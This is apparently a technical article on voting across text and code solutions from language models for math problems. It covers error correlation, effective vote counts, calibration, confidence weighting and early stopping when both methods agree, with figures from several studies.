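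*r* = (variance of the success rate between problems) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the average accuracy. If a model with *p* = 80% has an 80% chance of solving each problem, the variance is zero and so is *r*. If it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest, *r* is 1.

If text and code errors were uncorrelated, problems that are hard in text would be no harder than average in code. That is implausible when the same model reads the same question. The 4% shared-error rate under independence is therefore a useful reference point, but no realistic pair of methods would reach it.

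### How many independent votes are 40 samples worth?

Correlation limits voting as well. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of *N* independent votes, each with accuracy *p*, has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. If every pair of votes has correlation *r*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*. The votes are then as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

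effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

Eight votes with a correlation of *r* = 0.3 count as about 2.6 independent votes (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.3)). Each added vote helps less than the last, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 3.3 here.

The formula assumes that all votes are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. It also ignores whether the wrong votes agree with each other. If they are scattered across different answers, the right answer can win with well under half of the votes, so an effective number of 2 doesn't mean that voting is only as good as two samples.

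Yu and colleagues measured *r* for several small open models on GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-7B it was about 0.59, so 32 samples were equivalent to 1.7 independent votes. The equivalent was 1.9 votes for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.1 for Mistral-7B, and 2.5 for Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that reasons at length before answering.

Correlation between samples lowered the stronger model's voting accuracy and raised the weaker model's. A vote counted as correct if more than half of the 32 samples were right. Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.9%, but would have scored 100.0% if its samples had been independent. Mistral-7B scored 42.4%, but would have scored 20.6%, because most of its samples were wrong and independent samples would have produced a wrong majority more often.

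They then replaced eight samples from one prompt with one sample from each of eight different prompts, which for math included an algebraic and an estimation-based approach. Averaged over five models, the correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.31 on GSM8K, but only from 0.51 to 0.47 on MATH. The average change in accuracy was within 2 points in each subject area, up in some and down in others. Less correlated votes help little unless the new prompts also keep the individual answers accurate.

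For ChatGPT, replacing the second text run with code lowered the correlation from 0.48 to 0.41, a smaller drop than using different text prompts produced on the same benchmark. The models and settings differ too much for a fair comparison, but code is not the only way to make samples less alike.

ChatGPT's figures also give a rough idea of what a mixed vote could gain. In a vote with equal numbers of text and code samples, each vote has *N*/2 − 1 partners of its own kind and *N*/2 of the other kind. If the correlation is 0.48 within each method and 0.41 between them, then:

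- 40 text samples count as 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.48) = 2.0 votes.
- 20 text and 20 code samples count as 40 / (1 + 19 × 0.48 + 20 × 0.41) = 2.2 votes.

This calculation assumes that code samples resemble each other as much as text samples do, and it uses correlations from runs at or near temperature 0. Samples at the usual temperature of 0.7 would probably be less alike. Still, the result suggests a modest improvement rather than a doubling of the evidence.

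### Do models that write differently fail differently?

Using several models instead of one doesn't remove the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Together, the nine models were worth about two independent votes.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models fail together. They compared the text that 38 models wrote in response to 100 open-ended prompts and inferred from it how differently the models produce their answers, without using information about how developers built or trained the models.

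The starting point is file compression. If two responses share a lot of structure, a compressor can store them together in much less space than separately. With *C*(*x*) as the compressed size of response *x*, and *xy* as the two responses joined together, the distance between them is:

(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Length and letter frequencies also affect this number, so Tieman and Markou recalculated it after shuffling the characters of each response, and removed whatever the shuffled versions could predict. The remainder reflects how each response is ordered and structured.

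They then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME. Pairs that differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers, after adjusting for accuracy and for differences in what the responses meant. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four.

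Diversity had a similarly modest effect on voting. Among all possible teams of five models, the 200 most diverse gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable teams. They gave 72.4 right answers, compared with 71.6.

Before the correction for length and letter frequencies, greater distance went with slightly *more* shared wrong answers. Once structure was held constant, differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors either. Outputs that look very different can still share errors, which is a reason for caution about text and code. They look less alike than any two English solutions do, even when both follow the same mistaken plan. But the experiment compared whole models, so it doesn't show how much switching from text to code reduces shared errors within one model.

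### Harder problems

For AIME-level problems, there seems to be no published two-by-two table that compares text with plain code reasoning. Separate accuracies don't show how many errors the two methods share. GPT-5-nano failed on 29 of 60 AIME problems with text and 23 with code, so the number of shared errors could be anywhere from 0 to 23, and oracle accuracy from 61.7% to 100%. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* also reports text and code separately, as pass@k curves on AIME 2024 and 2025.

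The closest available figures come from Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. They compared Qwen3-8B reasoning in text with a version that they had trained to run Python while it reasoned. The test was a set of 512 especially difficult olympiad-level problems, with 256 attempts per problem for each model. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right, the results were:

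| | Solved with tools | Not solved with tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with text** | 66.6% | 1.8% |
| **Not solved with text** | 15.4% | 16.2% |

The phi coefficient between the two models' errors is about 0.59. Adding tools to text raises the ceiling by 15.4 points, but adding text to tools raises it by only 1.8. That 1.8-point gain may be due to the extra attempts, since doubling tool attempts from 128 to 256 raised the share of solved problems by 1.9 points. Part of the tool model's lead may also come from its additional training. The tool model mixes words and code in one solution, so it already has some of the strengths of text that plain code reasoning lacks.

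Lin and Xu's AIME results show how much a second text attempt helps, which future comparisons with code can use as a control. A second text attempt raised the share of problems solved at least once from 63.3% to 71.8% on AIME 2024, and from 51.8% to 60.7% on AIME 2025. Both results imply a phi of about 0.64 between two text attempts. An equally accurate code attempt would add more than a second text attempt only if its phi with the first text attempt were lower than that.

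## Does voting across both methods, or trusting the more confident one, beat a single method?

Unlike an oracle, a real system has to choose an answer without knowing which one is right. A simple way is to sample many text solutions and many programs, then pick the most common answer. Saparkhan and colleagues tested this by replacing 40 samples of one kind with 20 text solutions and 20 programs.

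### Three ways to count the votes

Let *T*(*y*) be the number of text solutions that give the answer *y*, and *C*(*y*) the number of programs that do. The study compares three rules:

- **Pooling** returns the answer with the largest total, *T*(*y*) + *C*(*y*).
- **The confidence rule** returns the answer with the largest count within either method, max(*T*(*y*), *C*(*y*)). The method whose samples agree more with each other decides.
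- **The agreement rule** looks first at answers that occur in both methods and returns the one with the largest total. If no answer occurs in both, it pools all the votes.

Two invented problems show how the rules can part ways:

| Text votes | Code votes | Pooling | Confidence rule | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 11, B 9 | C 12, B 8 | B (17 votes) | C (12 votes) | B (17 votes) |
| A 18, B 2 | C 17, B 3 | A (18 votes) | A (18 votes) | B (5 votes) |

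On the first problem, pooling returns an answer that isn't the top answer in either method. On the second, the agreement rule returns an answer with 5 votes out of 40. Choosing that answer would make sense if text and code almost never made the same mistake, but with 20 samples of each, a common mistake can easily appear a few times in both. In the bus problem, two text solutions and three programs might all give 3 minutes because they don't subtract the remainder from 12.

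If the same answer wins both the text vote and the code vote, all three rules return it. The rules can differ only where the two votes disagree, which limits how far apart their scores can be.

### What mixing the samples gained

Saparkhan and colleagues ran five models on 500 problems from each of five datasets: GSM8K, SVAMP, MATH, FinQA (calculations from company financial reports) and TabMWP (word problems with tables). Below, dataset scores are averaged over the five models, and model scores are averaged over the five datasets.

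| | Text vote (40) | Code vote (40) | Pooling (20 + 20) | Confidence rule (20 + 20) | Agreement rule (20 + 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 70.4% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| TabMWP | 88.2% | 86.3% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| SVAMP | 94.8% | 94.3% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| GSM8K | 95.7% | 93.9% | 96.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| MATH | 74.2% | 68.2% | 76.0% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 70.6% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 77.0% |
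| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 85.0% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 86.3% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 87.7% | 87.0% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.6% | 87.9% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| **Average** | 84.6% | 82.9% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.5% |

All three rules beat both single-method votes in every row, but the gain is small compared with the gain from voting itself. A single text solution was right 81.4% of the time on average. Voting among 40 text solutions added 3.2 points, and replacing half of them with programs added about one more point.

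The gain was largest on MATH, at 1.6 to 2.1 points over the text vote, even though the code vote scored six points lower there. On TabMWP it was only 0.2 points. Part of the average gain comes from not having to know which method suits a dataset. Choosing the better method for each dataset, with programs on FinQA and text everywhere else, would have averaged 84.9%, which is 0.7 points below pooling.

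Pooling raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.7 points over its text vote and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.7, but DeepSeek-R1 had fewer errors to correct. For each of the five models, pooling reduced the text vote's errors by 5% to 7%.

The text vote used only one prompt, so the study doesn't show whether adding a second text prompt would have helped as much as adding code did. But Yu and colleagues found that mixing prompts left voting accuracy roughly unchanged.

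### Are these differences larger than chance?

The results tables give no confidence intervals, but a rough check is possible. Five models on 2,500 problems make 12,500 cases. If two rules differ in correctness on *d* of these cases, and each rule is equally likely to be the right one, their totals of correct answers will typically differ by about √*d* by chance.

Pooling leads the text vote by 1.0 point, or about 125 cases. Even if the two differed on as many as 1,250 cases, chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 35. The confidence rule leads pooling by 0.1 points, or about 12 cases. If these two differed on just 125 cases, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 11. The real margins of error are wider, because all five models answered the same problems and an odd question can cause several of them to err.

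Pooling beat the text vote on all five datasets, which would happen about 3% of the time if each dataset were a coin flip. The confidence rule beat pooling on two datasets, lost on one and tied on two. Saparkhan and colleagues find no significant difference between the three rules, but they take the confidence rule's slight lead as a sign that agreement within a method carries extra information. A lead of twelve cases out of 12,500 is too small to support that. There is slightly more reason to doubt the agreement rule, which did not beat pooling on any dataset.

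Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, used newer models and measured the uncertainty properly. They ran three open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking) on 150 problems from five contests held in 2025 and 2026. Their rule takes the winning answer from a vote among 16 text solutions and replaces it only if enough of eight programs agree on a different answer. To compute confidence intervals for the gain, they resampled the problems 10,000 times, keeping all results for each problem together.

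The text vote was right in 78.4% of cases. When the rule required six of the eight programs to agree, accuracy rose by 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 4.4). Thresholds of five, seven and eight gave gains of 1.7 to 2.5 points, and none of the intervals included zero. When eight more text solutions replaced the programs, the six-vote threshold raised accuracy by only 0.15 points (interval 0.00 to 0.37).

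So the benefit of adding code isn't limited to GPT-3.5 and other models of its time. The comparison with extra text is also the kind of control that Saparkhan and colleagues' study needs, although the extra text solutions in this comparison could only overrule the vote and were not counted in it. Ma and Zhang's intervals are more than three points wide because the rule changed the answer on only a handful of the 150 problems. A test of that size can't distinguish between rules that differ by a tenth of a point.

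### Can a much weaker method still help?

Saparkhan and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B on MATH. A single text solution was right 35.6% of the time, and a single program only 19.2%. Even so, replacing half of the text samples with programs raised the vote's accuracy from 46.6% to 48.4%.

Adding samples that are mostly wrong can still improve a vote if their wrong answers differ. Suppose that 20 text solutions give one wrong answer 8 times, the right answer 7 times, and five other answers once each. Of 20 programs, 4 give the right answer, and each of the other 16 either crashes or gives a different wrong number. Only 20% of the programs are right, but adding them gives the right answer 11 votes. The leading wrong answer has 8, or 9 if one of the programs also gives it. If the 16 faulty programs had all used the same wrong formula, their answer would have won instead.

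The team then trained the model to write better programs. They had it convert worked text solutions from the MATH training set into code, kept the 2,790 programs that gave the correct answer, and trained on those. A second training run used the original text solutions. Code accuracy rose from 19.2% to 32.4%, while text accuracy rose only from 35.6% to 36.4%. Voting among text answers alone reached 51.4%, and pooling them with code answers reached 52.8%.

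Saparkhan and colleagues describe this as a larger improvement over text-only voting, but for pooling, the lead over the text vote shrank from 1.8 points to 1.4. On 500 problems, that is a lead of nine problems before training and seven after, so the change could easily be noise. Still, the result shows that much better programs don't guarantee a much better mixed vote. Text may already have been getting some of the problems that the improved programs solve right.

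### Why the two vote shares are not on one scale

The confidence rule assumes that 12 matching programs are better evidence than 11 matching text solutions. That holds only if a given vote share corresponds to the same accuracy for both methods. Suppose text answers with a 55% vote share are right 80% of the time, while code answers with a 60% share are right 70% of the time. The confidence rule would choose the code answer, even though text answers with that vote share are right more often.

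Researchers describe this relationship between confidence and accuracy as calibration. A common way to measure it is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts problems into groups by confidence, such as those with a vote share from 50% to 60%, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (problems in group / all problems) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

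An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every group, so answers with a 60% vote share are right 60% of the time. An ECE of 0.15 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points on average.

Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, compared the calibration of text and code reasoning. They drew ten samples per problem at temperature 1 from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and two versions of Llama 2. The five datasets were GSM8K, GSM-HARD and three sets of non-mathematical or simple counting tasks. Code was better calibrated in 15 of the 20 comparisons: all ten with the OpenAI models and five of the ten with Llama 2. For GPT-3.5-turbo, expected calibration error was lower with code than with text, at 0.03 versus 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.05 versus 0.13 on GSM-HARD.

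These models are long out of date, so the 75% is weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting finding is that programs tend to follow a fixed pattern: they set up variables, calculate, and return the result. Kabra and colleagues measured the similarity of the ten solutions to each problem and the entropy of their answers, which is 0 if all ten are the same and about 3.3 if all ten differ. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5-turbo's programs resembled each other more than its text solutions did, and their answers varied less (entropy of 0.49 compared with 0.57). A rule that picks the more uniform method would therefore tend to choose code here, even though code was slightly less accurate, at 82.4% compared with 84.0% for text.

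Temperature changes the scale even within one method. These are the results for the larger Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K:

| Temperature | Code accuracy | Entropy of code answers | ECE, code | ECE, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 63.9% | 1.92 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 67.9% | 1.48 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 67.2% | 1.19 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 63.4% | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 58.4% | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

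As the temperature fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the programs' answers became far more uniform and their vote shares rose, but accuracy fell by almost nine points. Code was better calibrated than text at temperatures of 0.5 and above, and text was better calibrated at 0.3 and below, so which method is better calibrated depends partly on the sampling settings.

The confidence rule uses raw vote counts, so each crashed program counts against code even when the remaining programs are reliable. If 12 of 20 programs run and 9 of those agree, the agreeing programs make up 75% of those that gave an answer but only 45% of the total.

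The obvious remedy is to measure how often each method is right at each vote share on problems with known answers, and then compare those accuracies instead of the vote shares. But the measured accuracies may not carry over to another model, or even to another mode of the same model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the extended reasoning of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on and off, with everything else held fixed. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but their wrong answers coincided more often. On MATH-500, two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem from Qwen3-8B matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The direction was the same for both models on all five benchmarks in the study. Matching answers from a reasoning model can therefore be a repeated mistake.

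### Does weighting votes by confidence help?

Confidence-weighted voting gives every solution a weight rather than letting one method decide, and an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the solutions that give it. Plain voting is the special case in which every weight is 1. Researchers have tested confidence-weighted voting mostly on text solutions alone, which is an easier setting because all the weights come from the same method.

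In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tested voting in which each answer is weighted by the model's confidence in it. They used nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on GSM8K, MATH and two broader reasoning benchmarks. The best measure of confidence was the probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. With ten samples, weighting raised accuracy by 1.1% relative to plain voting, which would take a score of 80% to 80.9%. Plain voting needed 18.6 samples on average to do as well.

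The best-calibrated source of confidence was the least useful for voting. Asking for a bare yes or no gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005 and saved 10% of the samples, while using the probability of "yes" gave an ECE of 0.030 and saved 46%. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard questions right 5% of the time. A score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless in a vote because all the solutions to any one question would get the same weight.

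They therefore propose taking a right and a wrong solution to the same question and checking how often the right one has the higher score. Random scores would put the right one higher 50% of the time. The yes-or-no answers did so 52.2% of the time, and the probability of "yes" did so 62.3% of the time. Likewise, low calibration error for both text and code isn't enough for the confidence rule if both scores mainly track how hard the question is. The scores also need to show which method is more likely to be right on each question.

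On contest problems, weighting alone seems to do very little. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored solutions by how strongly the model favored its top choices at each token, then took a vote among 512 solutions per problem. Across three models and up to five benchmarks, weighting votes by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Keeping only the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence in their final stretch had larger effects. It raised GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025 but lowered it from 92.9% to 88.9% on the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament. Each contest set has 30 problems, so each of these changes amounts to about one problem. DeepSeek-8B's rise on the tournament, from 69.6% to 83.9%, is about four problems and harder to attribute to chance.

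Althoubi's results are more negative. The study compared seven weighting methods with plain voting among eight samples, using eight open models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 comparisons. None showed a significant improvement after correcting for the number of tests. Five did before the correction, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted vote gave the same result as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. This is less surprising given that overturning a 5-to-3 vote requires the minority's solutions to have an average weight more than 5/3 times that of the majority's.

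This doesn't necessarily contradict Taubenfeld and colleagues, since both results fit a gain of a point or less. A gain of 1% would be hard to detect on Althoubi's benchmarks, which have 83 to 500 problems each, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues used about 17,000 questions.

In *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026) give longer solutions less weight in the vote because long solutions are wrong more often. They adjust how much length counts as they go, treating the majority answer as correct. In two sets of experiments on contest and science questions, average accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.9% and from 71.8% to 73.7%. In a third, with four small models on GSM8K, MATH and MathQA, it rose from 56.7% to 62.4%.

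That last gain is somewhat doubtful. The 56.7% for plain voting comes from an earlier paper, so the two votes didn't use the same solutions. For one model, OLMo-2-7B, the reported accuracy on MATH rises from 42.5% to 54.2%, which is a lot for reweighting ten votes. Differences in sampling or answer matching could explain some of it. On AIME and Harvard-MIT problems, where the team ran plain voting itself, length weighting still beat it for both models and for every number of samples from 3 to 10. Althoubi also included length among the signals and found that it separated right from wrong solutions very well overall but didn't significantly improve the vote. Long solutions are partly just a sign of hard problems, which is the same issue as in the thought experiment.

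A more promising way to weight votes is to check whether the model reaches the same answer again from part of its solution. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each solution off after three quarters of its length, had the model write a new ending, and gave more weight to answers that reappeared. With GPT-OSS-120B on the February 2026 Harvard-MIT tournament, right answers reappeared 87.8% of the time and wrong ones 48.1%.

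To see why this can rescue a minority answer, suppose that a problem has only one right and one wrong candidate answer, and let *p* be the chance that a solution is right. If the new ending changes the answer, each candidate gets one equal, small vote, and these cancel out. What remains are the answers that reappeared, so with enough samples the right answer wins if:

*p* × 0.878 > (1 − *p*) × 0.481

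This holds for any *p* above about 35%, while plain voting needs more than 50%. Real problems have many wrong answers and different reproduction rates, so the threshold is illustrative. Across five reasoning models and four benchmarks, this weighting needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to reach the accuracy at which plain voting levels off. The older signals did poorly on the same test. For Ministral 3 14B on AIME 2025, a right solution had higher token confidence than a wrong one to the same problem only 41% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

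All these experiments weighted text solutions against other text solutions. A mixed vote would need weights that are comparable across methods, and several of these signals clearly aren't. Programs are usually shorter than text solutions, so a weight based on length would favor code whether or not its answer was right. Weights based on regenerated endings could have a similar problem, because programs vary less than text, and a faulty program may well repeat its wrong answer more often than a faulty text solution does.

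## How far can an answer be trusted when both methods give it?

A vote among 40 samples draws all 40 on every problem, although many problems are so easy that the first text solution and the first program give the same answer. If such a match is strong evidence that the answer is right, the other 38 samples are mostly unnecessary. A match is stronger evidence when two wrong solutions rarely give the same answer.

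### Why agreement is evidence

Correct solutions to a problem all lead to the same answer, but wrong ones can lead to different answers, such as 7 and 3 in the bus problem. Wei and colleagues note that faulty reasoning rarely reaches the right number by coincidence when there are no answer options to choose from. It also rarely reaches a particular wrong number by coincidence, so when two wrong answers match, both solutions most likely contain the same mistake.

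Let *R* be the share of problems that both methods get right, *W* the share that both get wrong, and *q* the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Then:

accuracy of matching answers = *R* / (*R* + *qW*)

The GSM8K results of Zhao and colleagues supply *R* and *W* but not *q*, so the table shows a range:

| Model | Text alone | Matches right if *q* = 10% | If *q* = 50% | If *q* = 100% |
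|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.4% | 96.7% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| ChatGPT | 80.8% | 98.5% | 93.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 | 94.6% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 96.9% |

Even if two wrong answers always matched, a matching answer would be right more often than a text answer in general, because matches are more common on easy problems. The same would be true of two text solutions that agree, so the case for using code depends on a lower *q*, the chance that two wrong answers match. Within one method, *q* can be high. It is 38% to 51% for text answers from Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, based on Althoubi's figures.

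In *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, Yue, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used agreement among GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to decide when to call GPT-4. They drew 20 answers per question from text prompts, code prompts or both. When a text prompt failed on a hard question, a second text prompt with different worked examples often produced the same wrong answer, while code tended to produce a different answer.

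The evidence for this is a handful of example questions, but the vote shares also support it. Yue and colleagues compared the average vote share on questions where the vote was right with the average where it was wrong. Mixing text and code lowered both averages but widened the gap between them, which makes a low vote share a better sign that an answer is wrong. The gap grew most on Navigate, a set of questions about following directions, so the benefit for mathematics may be smaller.

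### A rule for stopping early

Saparkhan and colleagues use matches to decide when to stop sampling. Their rule has four steps:

1. Draw a text solution and a program, and keep alternating between the two.
2. Compare text answers with code answers. Each comparison is a trial that ends in a match or a mismatch.
3. After each trial, update the probability that the matching answer is "safe".
4. Return the answer once this probability exceeds 0.975. Otherwise, continue sampling.

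An answer is safe if it is right, or if full sampling would also get the problem wrong. Stopping with a safe answer therefore never causes an error that full sampling would have avoided.

The rule needs three numbers, which the team estimates from data. For GPT-4o they are:

- *c* = 0.862, the chance that an answer is safe before any comparison
- *a*₁ = 0.667, the chance that a trial ends in a match
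- *a*₂ = 0.999, the chance that a matching answer is safe

Bayes' rule turns these into the chance of a match in each case:

- If the answer is safe: *a*₁*a*₂ / *c* = 0.773
- If it is unsafe: *a*₁(1 − *a*₂) / (1 − *c*) = 0.005

The odds that the answer is safe start at about 6 to 1 (0.862 to 0.138). A match multiplies those odds by about 160, because it is that many times as likely with a safe answer as with an unsafe one. A mismatch multiplies them by about 0.23 (0.227/0.995).

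| Trials | Matches | Probability of being safe | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | Stop |
| 2 | 1 | 0.996 | Stop |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 | Stop |
| 4 | 1 | 0.92 | Continue |
| 5 | 1 | 0.73 | Continue |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9995 | Stop |

A single match is thus enough unless three or more mismatches come with it, and a second match settles the matter again.

The results depend heavily on *a*₂, which is hard to estimate. At 0.999, only one match in a thousand is unsafe, so a few problems in the data could change the estimate considerably. If *a*₂ were 0.99, one match in two trials would give a probability of 0.96, and the rule would continue. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. In practice, a program with the same bug every time produces a string of mismatches, and the rule counts each one as independent evidence.

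### Safe answers can be wrong

A wrong answer still counts as safe if text and code both misread the question and all 40 samples would misread it too. So a 0.999 probability that an answer is safe doesn't mean that it is right 99.9% of the time.

The study's appendix describes eight problems on which the first text solution and the first program agreed on a wrong answer. The full vote was also wrong on seven of them, so accepting the agreed answer without the full vote would not have lowered accuracy on those seven. The team picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

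The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often matching answers are right. Across five models and five datasets, the first text answer and the first code answer matched on 78.6% of problems. A version of the rule that accepts only this first match, and otherwise samples for longer, was right on 85.6% of all problems. Even if it was right on all of the other 21.4%, the matching answers must have been right at least 81.7% of the time. If it was right on half of the others, which seems more realistic, the matching answers were right about 95% of the time.

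The datasets behind this average differ widely. On GSM8K, stopping at the first match between any text answer and any code answer took 2.6 samples on average and gave 95.7% accuracy. On FinQA, which asks about company reports, it took 3.9 samples and gave 71.9%. With so few samples per problem, most of the FinQA answers probably came from a match. If so, many of those matches were wrong, and a user who treated a match on FinQA as near-certain proof would often be misled. Stopping early still didn't reduce accuracy on FinQA, since 40 text samples scored only 70.4%.

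### What happens when different models agree

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) directly measured how often agreed answers were correct, although the agreement was between four models instead of two methods. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each answered every problem once.

| Benchmark | Accuracy when all four agreed | Share of all problems with four matching wrong answers |
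|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 70.2% | 14.3% |

On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems. At least three agreed on 94%, and the answers they shared were correct 98.5% of the time.

The answer format explains part of the difference between benchmarks. AIME has a thousand possible answers and MMLU-Pro has only ten options, so wrong answers on MMLU-Pro often match. On GPQA, Liu also found that all the models misapplied some of the same conventions, such as by giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question asked for a different one.

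The rate at which all four models gave the same wrong answer was near zero on AIME and MATH-500, 1.4% on GSM8K, and 4.0% on OlympiadBench, which is higher than on GPQA. Liu's description of the rate as near zero on competition mathematics therefore does not hold for OlympiadBench. Some of the matching answers counted as wrong may be right, and the answer key wrong.

A simple model shows why adding more solvers helps. Suppose that each problem has one especially tempting wrong answer, and that a solver who goes wrong picks it with probability *s*. The chance that *M* solvers all give that answer is then:

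(chance that all *M* are wrong) × *s*^*M*

If a wrong solver picks the tempting answer with probability *s* = 0.7, two wrong solvers both pick it 49% of the time, and four all pick it 24% of the time. Four solvers are also less likely to all be wrong. A match between one text solution and one program from the same model is therefore probably weaker evidence than a unanimous panel of four. In Liu's data, errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated samples from one model and at 0.47 between models from different families. The study didn't compare text solutions with code.

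### How many samples does agreement save?

Saparkhan and colleagues compared several ways of stopping early with full votes. These are averages over the same five models and five datasets as before:

| Method | Accuracy | Samples per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full vote, text only | 84.6% | 40 |
| Full vote, text and code pooled | 85.6% | 40 |
| Text vote that stops at a clear majority | 84.6% | 7.2 |
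| Stop at the first match of any text and code answers | 85.4% | 4.3 |
| Same, but stop only above the probability threshold | 85.5% | 4.4 |
| Stop only if the first text and first code answers match, otherwise sample longer | 85.6% | 6.3 |

On average, stopping at the first match gives almost the same accuracy as using the probability calculation, with almost the same number of samples.

Stopping at the first match between text and code takes 9.3 times fewer samples than the full text vote, a reduction the study emphasizes. But a text vote that stops once one answer has a clear lead needs only 7.2 samples. Matching text against code takes about 40% fewer samples than that and is 0.8 points more accurate.

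The matching rule accounts for more of the saving than mixing text and code samples does. When the team alternated text and code but stopped only at a clear majority, they needed 8.2 samples for similar accuracy. The majority rule requires at least four samples per problem, while the matching rule can stop after two.

The team also tried stopping when the first two text solutions agreed, and separately when the first two programs agreed. Both versions were less accurate than the ones that matched text against code, and than a full vote with the same method. They also needed more samples. This is the most direct evidence that a match across methods deserves more trust than a match within one.

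The first-match rule needs more samples on harder problems. It took 2.5 samples on SVAMP and 2.6 on GSM8K, about half as many as the text vote with early stopping. On MATH it took 8.1, compared with 12.6 for the text vote. GPT-3.5 needed 12.8 samples on MATH and DeepSeek-R1 needed 6.6, so stronger models tend to reach a match sooner.

However, a method can put more effort into hard problems without code. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* proves that making more attempts at difficult questions uses a limited number of samples more efficiently.

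### When both methods make the same mistake

Python can't correct a misread question. In the bus problem, where the right answer is 9 minutes, a text solution might go like this:

> From 6:35 to 7:50 is 75 minutes. Since 6 × 12 = 72, there are 3 minutes left over. The wait is 3 minutes.

The faulty program that stops at the remainder also prints 3. Under the rule for GPT-4o, this match would stop the sampling and give the answer a 0.999 probability of being safe.

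Most of the failures that Saparkhan and colleagues describe are of this kind:

- **The wrong quantity.** Three classes have 20 students each, and half of all the students are girls. The first two classes have 15 and 12 girls. How many boys are in the third? GPT-3.5 subtracted 27 from 30 and answered 3 with both methods. That is the number of girls, so the class has 17 boys.
- **The wrong day.** Rick kills 10 wolves and 15 cougars one night. The next day, he kills three fewer cougars than the night before and three times as many wolves as cougars. Both of GPT-3.5's solutions tripled the first night's 15 cougars instead of the second day's 12, and gave a total of 82 animals instead of 73.
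- **Off by one.** A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses. GPT-4o answered that Carlos starts earning money after 12 years. After 12 years he has only recovered the $90, so the expected answer is 13.
- **The wrong starting value.** Mike paid $1.25 for a stamp three years ago and has just received an offer of twice that amount. The offer doubles every three years. Both of Qwen3-Coder's solutions started from $1.25 and predicted $20 in 12 years, but starting from the current $2.50 gives $40.
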